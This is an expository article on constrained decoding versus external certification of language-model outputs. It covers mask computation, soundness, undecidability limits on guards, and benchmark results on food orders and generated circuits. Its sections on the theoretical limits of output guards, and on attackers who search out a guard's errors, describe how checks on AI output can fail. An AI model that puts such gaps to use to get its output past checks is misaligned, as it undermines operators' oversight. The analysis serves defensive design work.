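# Can constrained decoding replace external certification of language-model outputs?

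## What do a constrained decoder and an external certifier each do?

In constrained decoding, a language model generates text while software blocks, at every step, any continuation that would break a formal rule. In external certification, a program, a model or a person separate from the generator checks the finished text before anyone relies on it. Constrained decoding is now an ordinary product feature. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, explain how to send a model a schema (a formal description of the fields an answer must contain) and get back an answer that fits it.

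A decoder that makes forbidden outputs impossible to write can remove the need to check the finished output, but whether it does depends largely on the rule being enforced. Where it does, the check would find nothing, and the operator could save the expense of running it.

An online shop uses an assistant built on a language model to settle refund requests. For each request the assistant emits a short record in JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named fields, and payment software acts on it. A typical record reads `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 80}`. Five rules govern what the shop may pay:

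1. The record has a valid format: the decision is "approve" or "deny", and the amount is a whole number of dollars.
2. The amount is at most 100 dollars.
3. The amount is at most the price that the customer paid.
4. One customer receives at most 200 dollars in refunds per day.
5. The item really was defective.

Suppose the customer paid 60 dollars for a kettle and has already been refunded 150 dollars today. The record above satisfies rules 1 and 2. It breaks rule 3 because 80 dollars is more than the customer paid, and rule 4 because it brings the day's total refunds to 230 dollars. The record alone doesn't show either violation, and finding them requires the order and the day's payments. Checking rule 5 requires information about the kettle.

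### The decoding loop

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text that is often part of a word. Given the prefix, the output written so far, the model computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The generating software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. It stops when it selects a special end token.

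Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged and restricts which tokens can be sampled after the model has computed its probabilities. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method and uses it to generate code that calls web services. A completion engine reads the prefix and checks whether each token in the vocabulary could come next under the rule. The list of allowed tokens is called the mask. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and samples the next token. The engine then computes a new mask for the longer prefix, because the tokens that may follow an opening brace differ from those that may follow `"amount":`.

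Write *p*(*v* | *w*) for the model's probability of token *v* after prefix *w*, and *A*(*w*) for the mask. The software samples from the distribution *q*, which Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, derive from the scores:

$$q(v \mid w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid w)}{\sum_{u \in A(w)} p(u \mid w)} & \text{if } v \in A(w), \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In their version the decoder adds minus infinity to the score of each forbidden token before the softmax, which comes to the same thing.

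After the refund assistant has written `{"decision": "`, the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70, "deny" 0.05 and "maybe" 0.25. For simplicity, this example treats each possible answer as a single token. Rule 1 doesn't allow "maybe", so the mask contains only "approve" and "deny", whose probabilities sum to 0.75. Dividing by that sum gives 0.933 for "approve" and 0.067 for "deny", and "maybe" drops to 0.

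The odds between "approve" and "deny" are still 14 to 1. But a quarter of the model's probability had lain on an answer that expressed doubt, and rescaling has moved nearly all of it to approval. The record will have the right form whatever the state of the kettle. (Over a whole output, Alpay and Senturk prove, rescaling can also give valid outputs different relative chances from those they have under the model itself.)

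*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of the mask with a prompt that asks for a JSON object containing a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Without the mask, the model writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`, which has the right content but lacks most of its quotation marks and has a stray comma before the closing brace, so a program that expects JSON will reject it. With the mask, the model writes `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`.

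The engine's job is harder because tokens do not line up with grammar symbols. One token may hold a whole symbol such as `true`, a fragment such as `tru`, or two symbols such as `}]`. According to Bhat and colleagues, testing every token from scratch would take seconds per step, while a usable system has milliseconds. Practical decoders therefore do much of the work in advance, which requires extra code that can contain mistakes.

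### Viable prefixes, soundness and completeness

To decide whether a token may come next, a constrained decoder has to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a framework for constraining generated programs, gives the example of a model that must write a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The model has so far produced `1+2`. The decoder allows another 2 next, because the model could then complete the sum as `1+221`, whose terms are odd and whose total, 222, is even. It masks the plus sign, which would make the even number 2 a term of the sum and leave no valid continuation.

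A prefix is viable if some continuation turns it into an output that meets the specification, the written formal rule that the decoder applies. Let *L* be the set of all texts that meet the specification and *V* the vocabulary. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the exact mask in one line:

$$A(w) = \{\, v \in V : \text{there is a text } y \text{ such that } wvy \in L \,\}$$

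The decoder may allow the end token only when the text so far belongs to *L*. In the refund example, with rules 1 and 2 as the specification, the prefix `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 10` is viable. The mask allows a 0 next, which makes the amount 100. It excludes a 5, because 105 is too large and more digits would only increase it. It also excludes the end token, because the closing brace is missing.

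A decoder is sound if it never allows an output that breaks the specification, and complete if it never excludes an output that meets it. Bhat and colleagues state both properties for single steps. From a viable prefix, a sound checker allows only tokens that keep the prefix viable, and a complete checker allows all of them. Alpay and Senturk show that soundness at each step implies soundness for whole outputs. Generation starts from an empty prefix, which is viable as long as *L* is not empty. Each allowed token keeps the prefix viable, and the end token is allowed only when the text belongs to *L*, so every output that reaches the end token meets the specification.

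The proof covers only outputs that reach the end token. A length limit can stop generation before that, leaving only a viable prefix. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn developers about this case and add that a model's refusal on safety grounds may not fit the schema.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A refund decoder that permits only the record `{"decision": "deny", "amount": 0}` would satisfy all five rules, because it never pays a refund. Completeness rules out such a decoder. It also means that if the model would have written a valid output without the constraint, it writes the same output with it. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) describes this property as minimally invasive.

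### What a certifier receives and returns

An external certifier checks the output after the decoder has finished. Its operator can also give it current records and evidence from outside the system. For the refund, a certifier could look up the price of the kettle, add up what the customer has received today, and read a technician's report on the returned item. It can still pass a forbidden output (a miss) or reject a permissible one (a false block).

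In the simplest case, a certifier returns yes or no. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) models it as a function that always maps the same output to the same value, either 1 or 0. In the paper's own design, the certifier issues a card with one of four verdicts (certified, partial, residue or abstain) and details such as the freshness of the evidence. "Residue" means the largest part of an answer that the checks can support. A separate policy then uses the card to accept, reject or downgrade the output, depending on the use.

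A certifier may also pass along a certificate, which is evidence attached to the output that another party can check without trusting the generator. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes one for the actions of AI agents. The certificate names the policy and the proposed action, gives the public data needed to check the action, identifies the verification key and parameters, and includes a short cryptographic proof. The proof shows that there are some private data that, together with the public data, satisfy the policy. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. For example, a shop could prove to its bank that a refund does not exceed the purchase price without showing the bank its order records.

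When a separate validator checks a certificate, it matters little who produced it. *DafnyCert* (2026), which concerns specifications for programs in the verification language Dafny, states that a faulty tool, person or language model can cause a certificate to be missing but can never get its validator to accept an invalid one. Users therefore have to trust the validator and Dafny itself, whereas with a decoder alone they have to trust the software that generated the output.

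Checking the finished text is not enough to make a system a certifier. The decoding algorithm of Nagy and colleagues ends by testing the complete text against the specification, which keeps the algorithm sound even if the step-by-step checks let a dead-end prefix through. But this test runs inside the generating system and applies the same specification, so it uses no new records, and an outsider has no more reason to trust it than to trust the mask.

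Koomullil argues that a random generator with any chance, however small, of producing an invalid output cannot guarantee validity, so a deterministic validator must follow it. This is true, but a sound mask removes that chance for every rule in the specification. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether rules that a mask can enforce need a separate check, but it does support one for the other rules.

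### Three sets of outputs

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sets of programs: those the model generates with more than negligible probability, those the constraints allow, and those the user wants. The same division works for refunds. The first set is what the model tends to write, such as generous approvals to customers who complain at length. The second contains the outputs allowed by the specification, which is whatever the developer managed to write down, perhaps only rules 1 and 2. The third, the permissible set, contains the outputs that are in fact acceptable. Here, those are the outputs that satisfy all five rules, whether or not anyone has formalised those rules.

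A constrained decoder forces the model's output to meet a specification, but the specification can allow outputs that are not permissible and exclude outputs that are. An 80-dollar refund for the 60-dollar kettle meets a specification made of rules 1 and 2, but is not permissible. A developer who writes "less than 100" where the rule says "at most 100" excludes a proper refund of exactly 100 dollars. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for food-ordering assistants, measures the most dangerous kind of mismatch. It counts an "unsafe acceptance" when the model marks an order as accepted but a separate verifier flags it as one nobody should carry out, for example because a dish conflicts with an allergy, and this can happen even when the order is valid JSON.

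Certifiers can have the same problem. Gabbay states that his certificate proves compliance only with the encoded policy and cannot show that the policy was the right one. A certifier that checks output against the decoder's own specification misses whatever that specification omits. To catch those errors, it needs a fuller specification or facts that the decoder did not have.

### Five conditions for dropping the certifier

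For an operator to drop the separate certifier and lose nothing by it, five things have to be true.

1. The specification matches the permissible set. Where it is too loose, a perfectly sound decoder will still emit forbidden outputs.

2. The software can compute the mask. Nagy and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether a prefix has an acceptable completion, even for rules that are decidable on each finished program. Products impose narrower limits of their own. OpenAI's schemas accept a maximum for a number, while Anthropic's interface returns an error for one, so a developer can write rule 2 directly as a numerical limit in the first and not in the second.

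3. The necessary facts are available during generation and stay true until somebody uses the output. The price of the kettle will not change. The customer's total for the day will, if another request goes through between the writing of the record and the payment.

4. The decoder is correctly built. When Bhat and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof for a published decoding algorithm, they found a bug that could let the end token through in the middle of an unfinished symbol. Anthropic tells developers that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, with no error to flag it.

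5. Whoever relies on the output has grounds to trust that the decoder ran. Payment software that receives `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 60}` cannot tell from those characters whether any mask was in force when the model wrote them, and the shop's bank knows even less.

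## Which sets of permissible outputs can a decoder enforce exactly?

Whether software can compute the mask depends on the kind of rule. If the written specification matches the permissible set, a decoder enforces that set exactly if it is sound (it produces only permissible outputs) and complete (it can produce all of them). Exact enforcement is routine for lists and most data formats, but impossible for some other rules, including a few that a program can easily check on a finished text.

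| Kind of rule | Example | Can a program check a finished text? | Can a program compute the exact mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list | Refund records under rules 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes, with a tree of allowed texts |
| Regular language | Item numbers separated by commas | Yes | Yes, with a finite automaton |
| Context-free language | Brackets nested to any depth | Yes | Yes, with a parser and a stack |
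| Rule that depends on context | References that must point to something | Yes, for the rules discussed below | For some rules |
| Truth or program behaviour | "Contains no false statement of arithmetic" | Not in general | Not in general |

### Lists, automata and grammars

The refund records form a finite list. Rules 1 and 2 allow two decisions and 101 amounts, from 0 to 100, which makes 202 records if the layout is fixed. The decoder can store them as a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf spells out one record. As the model writes, the decoder follows the tree, and the mask allows only tokens that continue along a branch from the current position. Every branch ends in a complete record, so no allowed token leads to a dead end.

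If the shop's software looks up the price of the kettle before generation, rule 3 cuts the list to 122 records. Rule 4 then cuts it to 102, because the customer has 50 dollars of allowance left. A lack of reliable facts, not the complexity of the rules, therefore stops a decoder from enforcing rules 4 and 5.

A regular language is a set of texts that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, two states are enough to recognise comma-separated lists of item numbers of any length, such as `12,7,305`. The automaton is in the state "digit needed" at the start and after a comma. After a digit it is in the state "inside a number", where another digit, a comma or the end may follow. No tree could hold all the valid lists, because there are infinitely many, but the mask depends only on the current state.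 From "inside a number", the decoder allows the token `5,1` and blocks the token `,,` because a digit must follow the first comma. A developer can compute the result for every state and token in advance, which gives a table of 200,000 entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

From every state that the automaton can reach, some path must lead to a state in which the text may end. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) calls this the prefix property. In a finite automaton, the developer can find the states that violate it with a simple search of the state diagram and remove them.

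*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that lists of banned phrases are regular too. Such rules can take some account of context, for instance by banning a word unless a certain other word comes directly after it.

A finite automaton cannot handle brackets nested to any depth, because it would need separate states for every depth. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting, and a parser recognises it with the help of a stack, a memory in which it adds and removes items only at the top. When the parser reads an opening bracket, it puts the bracket on the stack, and when it reads a closing bracket it removes the matching one. To decide whether the token `}]` may come next, the decoder looks for `{` on top of the stack and `[` directly beneath it. It allows the end token only when the stack is empty. (A schema that limits the depth of nesting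 needs no stack, since a finite automaton can count up to a fixed number.)

For context-free grammars, Bhat and colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, that their checker allows exactly the prefixes of texts in the target language. To show completeness, they followed an arbitrary valid text token by token and proved that the mask never excludes the next token. Soundness was harder because they had to show that every allowed prefix leads to some finished text. The parser can supply a sequence of grammar symbols that would complete the text, but they also had to prove that the lexer, which groups characters into those symbols, can produce that sequence from actual characters, apart from white space that the parser ignores.

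### References to other parts of the text

Many useful rules relate distant parts of a text. A program has to declare a variable before using it, and a reference to "item 3" makes sense only if there is an item 3. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) enforces rules of this sort on a small language model that translates English sentences into discourse representation structures, a formal notation for meaning. In this notation, `Patient +2` links an event to a concept that appears two places later. A text can satisfy a context-free grammar and still contain a reference that points to nothing.

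Zhang's automaton keeps a register of the concepts introduced so far and a list of unresolved references. It rejects a backward reference at once if the reference points past the beginning of the text. It accepts a forward reference but blocks the end token until the missing concept is introduced. The full version also tracks whether the concepts form a connected graph without cycles. A decoder can enforce these rules even though they go beyond context-free grammars.

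A decoder can enforce a set of permissible outputs exactly partly because it controls when the text ends. A filter that passes on events from a source it doesn't control can enforce fewer rules exactly. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, consider a filter that must leave every valid series of events unchanged and never let an invalid one through. They prove that, for regular rules, such a filter exists only if every prefix of a valid series is itself valid. Their counterexample is the rule that each risk event must have a later challenge event. If the filter passes the risk event and the source then sends nothing more, the filter has let an invalid series through. If it withholds the event, it alters a valid series in which the challenge was about to come. A decoder enforcing the same rule would not end the text before the challenge.

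However, no general method works for rules that depend on context. Each rule needs its own viability test, and sometimes no exact test exists. One such rule is that a program must be well typed, meaning that it applies operations only to suitable kinds of data. The prefix `1 + myString` looks like an error because it adds a number to a piece of text, but the model might continue it to `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. Nagy and colleagues enforce type rules for a subset of the programming language TypeScript and note that no viability test for this problem can be both sound and complete.

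### Checking a text and judging a prefix

Checking a finished text requires looking only at that text, whereas masking tokens during decoding requires considering every possible continuation of the unfinished text, and there may be infinitely many. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which this makes the decoder's problem far harder than the checker's.

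In their first example, a valid text consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. One such formula is

$$(A_1 \vee \neg A_2 \vee A_3) \wedge (A_1 \vee \neg A_4),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The assignment 1101 sets the first, second and fourth variables to true and the third to false. Both brackets contain *A*₁, which is true, so the whole formula is true and the text is valid. A checker only has to insert the values and evaluate the formula, which is fast even for long formulas.

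Now suppose that the model has written the formula but no assignment yet. The prefix is viable if at least one assignment makes the formula true. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Solutions are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. Practical solvers are much faster than trying every assignment for many formulas, but they aren't guaranteed to be faster for the hardest ones.

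One might hope to escape by letting the model write only formulas that are known to be satisfiable. The proof by Lin and colleagues shows why this fails. Take any formula φ with *j* variables and build a new one:

$$\varphi' = (\neg A_1 \wedge \neg A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg A_{j+1}) \vee (A_1 \wedge \text{Shift}(\varphi)).$$

Shift(φ) is φ with every variable renumbered one place up. The new formula, φ′, is always satisfiable, because setting all its variables to false makes it true. But an assignment that starts with 1 can satisfy φ′ only if the rest of the assignment satisfies φ. After the prefix φ′, the exact mask therefore contains the token 1 if and only if φ is satisfiable, so a fast algorithm for computing the mask would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

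Under the standard complexity-theory assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, Lin and colleagues prove that no ordinary language model can give positive probability to exactly these texts if its computing time and number of parameters grow only polynomially with the length of the text. More training data doesn't change this. The limit also applies to a model combined with a mask, because the combination is still a procedure that computes probabilities for the next token.

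The difficulty disappears when the assignment comes before the formula, as Lin and colleagues show in another proof. The generator writes any assignment, say 010, and then adds clauses one at a time. It may close a clause only when the clause contains a literal that is true under 010, and it may end the formula once every variable has appeared. Each step takes little computation, and the generator can still produce every valid pair. Where a developer controls the format, it can therefore help to have the model write the evidence before the claim it supports.

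The second example replaces the formula with a program, which makes the decoder's problem impossible to solve rather than just slow. A valid text consists of a program followed by a number of steps within which the program halts. A checker can verify a finished text by running the program for that many steps, so the check always ends. But once the model has written the program, the prefix is viable only if the program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no software can compute the exact mask. Lin and colleagues use a full record of the program's run instead of a step count, which makes the check fast as well. Unlike the result about formulas, this one needs no unproved assumption.

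A decoder for these texts cannot allow every valid text and also avoid dead ends, which are prefixes that no valid text begins with. If it allows only programs that it can prove to halt, it excludes some valid texts. If it allows every program, the model can write one that runs forever, and the decoder would then let it keep adding digits but never let it stop.

### Length limits, backtracking and resampling

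Real systems limit the length of an output, so the set of possible outputs is finite. A decoder could then in principle store all the valid ones in a tree, as with the refund records, but the size of the tree can grow exponentially with the length limit. In the program example, if the step count is limited to six digits, the decoder has to run the program for at most 999,999 steps. If the limit is twenty digits, a computer that performs a billion steps per second could need about 3,000 years.

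In Zhang's test on 1,132 sentences with a limit of 68 tokens, a decoder that blocked only immediately invalid tokens left 74 outputs unfinished. Zhang's alternative, accepting-path decoding, always keeps one verified completion that fits in the remaining space. At each step, it searches for a token that the model ranks highly and that leads to another completion it can find and verify within the limit. If it finds none, it uses the next token of the saved completion. This method produced a valid output for every sentence and raised the average score for accuracy of meaning from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100, with invalid outputs counted as zero.

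The stored completion matters most when the search for new ones is unreliable. Zhang tested this by withholding half of the new completions. A decoder that needed a new completion at every step then finished only 572 of the 1,132 outputs, while accepting-path decoding finished them all. But accepting-path decoding isn't complete, because when the search misses a completion that exists, the decoder steers the model away from a valid output.

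When a backtracking decoder reaches a dead end, it removes some of the tokens it has written and tries another way. In Zhang's test with the 68-token limit, backtracking scored almost exactly as well as accepting-path decoding, but it withdrew 567 tokens across 99 outputs. Withdrawing text does no harm if nobody has seen it yet, but an application that shows or acts on each part as it arrives cannot take it back. Backtracking also doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. In the formula example, the decoder may have to try exponentially many assignments before it gives up on a formula, and in the program example it may never find out that it should give up.

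Resampling is simpler still. The model writes a whole output, a program checks it, and the model starts again if the output fails. This works for both of Lin and colleagues' examples, because the finished texts are easy to check, and it needs no viability test. But it is a form of generate-and-certify, since the guarantee comes entirely from the check on the finished output.

Resampling may not produce a valid output even after several attempts, because failures concentrate on difficult inputs. Suppose that a model always fails on half of its inputs and never on the other half. Eight attempts would leave half of the inputs unsolved, whereas independent failures at the same average rate of 50 percent would leave only 0.4 percent unsolved. Zhang found a milder version of this. When the model was trained on only 600 sentences, eight samples contained no valid output for 10.2 percent of inputs,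 13 times the share that independent failures would predict. With the full training set of 9,057 sentences, that share was 0.4 percent, and choosing among valid samples worked nearly as well as accepting-path decoding.

A stored fallback solves this problem. In a proof by Lin and colleagues, the generator switches to a stored text known to be valid where ordinary resampling would reject a text and try again. The refund assistant could similarly switch to a stored record that denies the refund or, better, one that passes the request to an employee.

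A mask guarantees that the output is in the permitted set, but the decoder may not find the best output in that set, even when the mask is easy to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that finding the output to which the model gives the highest probability is NP-hard even when the only constraint is a list of allowed tokens for each position, which makes the mask trivial. The proof uses a model that writes random truth values and can end its text only if they satisfy a certain formula. Finding any permitted output with a probability above zero then requires solving the formula.

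### Rules that no program can check

The rules in the last row of the table are difficult to check even on finished text. One example is the rule that an output may contain no false sentence of arithmetic. Amer and colleagues explain that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can sort all sentences of arithmetic into true and false. An algorithm does exist for sentences that use addition but not multiplication.

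Rules about what programs do have the same problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) were early to apply this to language models in *LLM Censorship*, using Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So if a provider wants to forbid programs that behave in a certain way, no filter can sort all programs correctly. Glukhov and colleagues add that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but that the difficulty of detecting malicious software suggests the problem is hard in practice too.

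Amer and colleagues generalize this to show which policies can be enforced. They define a guard as a yes-or-no certifier that sees both the prompt and the finished output, and they call it exact if it has no misses or false blocks. They assume that the generator is unrestricted, meaning that it can produce any finite text given some prompt and some sequence of random choices. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every text whether the policy forbids it.

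An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, any exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides the policy. To determine whether the policy forbids a given text, the algorithm runs the generator on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces that text. The search always succeeds because every text is a possible output. The algorithm then gives the guard the text and the prompt that produced it, and returns the guard's verdict.

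If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many texts, so a guard without misses must have infinitely many false blocks. A guard with only finitely many errors could be repaired with a list of exceptions, and the result would be an exact guard, which cannot exist. This holds even if the guard is a language model. Every randomised guard also errs at least half the time on some output.

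These results concern checks on finished outputs, but a theorem in the paper's appendix covers any generator that emits only permitted texts, including a decoder. If no program can list all the permitted texts, every such generator misses infinitely many of them. This is because a program can list all of a generator's outputs by running it on every prompt with every sequence of random choices. If the generator missed only finitely many permitted texts, adding those would complete the list, contradicting the assumption. No program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic. The same is true of programs that never perform a harmful action, because watching a program for any length of time doesn't prove that it won't perform one later.

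Some undecidable sets can still be listed, and a generator can enforce them exactly. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but a generator can produce exactly the programs that do. It picks a program and a number of steps at random, then runs the program for up to that many steps. If the program halts, the generator outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs a fixed program that is known to halt. Every halting program is a possible output, because some number of steps is large enough for it to finish. No certifier could check membership in this set from the program text alone, because the text doesn't include a number of steps within which the program halts. A token-by-token mask cannot enforce the set, because it would have to decide at the end token whether the finished program halts.

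If outputs have at most *n* characters, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact guard exists, if only as a gigantic table. But Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct the right guard for every *n*.

Guards for undecidable policies can still work well, because the theorem sets no minimum for their average error. The theorem is about how many texts a guard gets wrong, and infinitely many texts can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, more than 99 percent of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in this set never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 1 percent of the time. No single algorithm can build such guards for every finite set, because someone still has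 to establish which of the texts are permitted.

A low average error rate gives less assurance when an attacker is searching for the errors. If a fraction α of uses come from an attacker who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes a loss of at least 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is at least 5 dollars per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs. A guard that never misses an impermissible output reduces σ to zero, but it wrongly blocks more permissible outputs.

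### Enforcing a smaller set

If some outputs are known to be permissible, an operator who cannot enforce the permissible set exactly can restrict the model to a subset of those outputs for which a decoder can compute the mask. Every output is then permissible, even if no algorithm could decide the original rule.

Glukhov and colleagues propose restricting a model to approved templates. An assistant that summarises emails, for example, could choose among sentences such as "[Sender's Name] requests a meeting on [Meeting Date] at [Meeting Time] for [Meeting Topic]". The templates are few enough for people to check the meaning of every one in advance. The model then only has to pick the most suitable template, and the decoder can use the mask for a finite list. However, each gap is a pointer to text stored elsewhere, which nobody has vetted, so an abusive meeting topic would reach the reader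 unless something else restricts it.

For generated programs, the operator can restrict the programming language. Amer and colleagues note that if every program halts within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, running it for that many steps shows whether it performs a harmful action on a given input. A language whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times meets this condition. Restricting only the layout of programs is not enough, because they can still compute whatever they could before.

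The smaller set leaves out some permissible outputs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that templates rule out many safe texts. In the extreme case, with templates for the inputs as well and no randomness, a lookup table could replace the language model. That may be acceptable for refund decisions, where a few hundred records cover everything the shop needs, but it would make little sense for an assistant meant to answer unforeseen questions.

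Amer and colleagues argue that not every extra restriction makes a system safer, because a restriction can also suppress a warning or a remedy. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a kettle gave off sparks, but the approved replies cover only refunds and deliveries. The assistant can offer a refund but can't tell the customer to unplug the kettle.

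## How far do format constraints reduce violations in practice?

A sound mask removes every violation of the written specification, so its practical value depends on how many of a model's errors are such violations. If the mask is also complete and the decoder always takes the most probable allowed token, outputs that were already valid stay the same, so the share of correct outputs can rise by no more than the share that violated the specification. For a model that breaks the schema in 3 percent of cases, the gain is at most 3 percentage points.

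The actual gain is usually smaller, because an output in the right format can still have the wrong content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) recommends that operators track a "wrong-valid-schema rate", which counts the failures that get past parsers and validators.

### Restaurant orders

Yin Li designed OrderBench, the food-ordering benchmark in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, so that a program can score every order exactly. The restaurant sells seven items, each with its own sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. The benchmark has 300 customer requests, 30 in each of ten categories, and a hand-coded correct answer for each. The model must return a record with a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety), the items, the customer's allergies and dietary restrictions, a clarifying question and reasons.

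Li gave every request to four open models, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google, each set to always pick the most probable token. Each model answered once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with the provider's strict JSON schema mode also on, for a total of 2,400 calls. A record counts as a semantic success only if the status, all item details and all stated restrictions are exactly right. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that nobody should carry out.

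| Model | Fits the schema | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% (−5.0 to +1.7) | 0.3% → 0.0% (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% (−3.3 to +2.0) | 15.0% → 14.3% (−2.0 to +0.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% (−0.7 to +9.3) | 13.3% → 8.3% (−8.0 to −2.0) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% (+0.7 to +3.7) | 45.0% → 41.7% (−6.0 to −1.0) |

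Each arrow goes from the value with the prompt alone to the value in strict mode, and the parentheses give the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in percentage points.

Strict mode removed all 119 schema violations, 94 of them by Llama and 25 by Gemma. Over the four models together, unsafe acceptances fell only from 221 to 193 out of 1,200. The reductions for Llama and Gemma are probably real, since their intervals exclude zero. GPT-OSS and Qwen never broke the schema, so the ceiling on their improvement was zero, and their semantic success did not improve. (It fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain.)

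Llama's measured semantic success rose by 4.3 points, against a ceiling of 31.3, and the gain could be due to chance. It is the net result of large changes in both directions. Success rose from 20 to 63 percent on orders that leave out an ingredient but fell from 53 to 37 percent on simple orders.

Semantic success is a strict measure, and many of the failures, such as leaving out a default size, would do little harm. GPT-OSS made some mistake in 18.7 percent of its 300 strict-mode records but accepted no unsafe order. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent for accepting unsafe orders, which might be too high for a busy restaurant handling allergies.

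In one of Qwen's strict-mode failures, the customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." The correct response is to reject the order for safety, but Qwen accepted fries with cheese sauce. The output satisfied the schema because every field had the right type and "accepted" is a permitted status. A more detailed schema could forbid cheese sauce in any record that lists dairy as a restriction, but the model also writes the list of restrictions, so it could satisfy that schema by leaving dairy out. A schema fixed in advance cannot check whether the record agrees with what the customer wrote.

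Another customer asked for a classic burger with pineapple, which the restaurant doesn't offer. The model should have asked for clarification, but it accepted pineapple as an extra. Here a schema could have expressed the rule by listing the permitted extras for each dish. The model accepted something that wasn't on the menu in 16.2 percent of all strict-mode cases. Even so, a mask might not have produced the correct response. If the model has already written "accepted" as the status, blocking "pineapple" may lead it to order a plain burger that the customer didn't ask for.

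Li warns that the rates are not estimates for any real restaurant, because the requests are synthetic, the menu is small and every model received the same prompt. An improved prompt or a fine-tuned model could do much better. Comparing the two modes is more informative than the absolute rates, because the modes differ only in schema enforcement.

### Generated circuits

In the pineapple case the schema left out a rule that it could have contained. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, separates errors more finely. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini designed 150 electronic circuits from descriptions in Persian, English and Spanish. It wrote each circuit as a list of components, each with a type from a fixed list of 38, a value and the numbered points, called nodes, to which its pins connect. The study then checked the same circuits at four levels:

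1. The output fits the schema. 147 of 150 passed.
2. The wiring is sound, meaning that the circuit has a ground, every pin connects to something and no power source has a short. 124 passed.
3. The circuit simulator ngspice runs the circuit. 133 passed.
4. The circuit contains the components that the task called for. 111 passed.

A schema-constrained decoder would have prevented only the three failures at the first level, or 2.0 percent of the outputs. One of these was an answer in Spanish prose, and the other two used component types that were not on the list, a relay and a Zener diode. In total, 33 outputs, including those three, failed the wiring check, the simulation or both. Before the final checks, the software had sent 67 first drafts with faulty wiring back to the model for repair, and 44 of them then passed the wiring check.

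A mask might even have hidden the relay problem. Hedayati Pirouzan designed the software to report an unsupported relay instead of replacing it with a switch, because a switch lacks the relay's coil and the resulting circuit would simulate without an error. A mask would force the model to choose one of the 38 listed types, so the software could run a circuit the user didn't request instead of reporting the unsupported relay.

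The simulator missed errors too. It ran 16 circuits that had failed the wiring check and gave no warning. Twelve of these had exactly the right components but one unconnected pin. To show the effect, Hedayati Pirouzan simulated two equal resistors that should divide 5 volts in half. When the far end of the second resistor is unconnected, no current flows, and the simulator reports 5.00 volts instead of 2.50.

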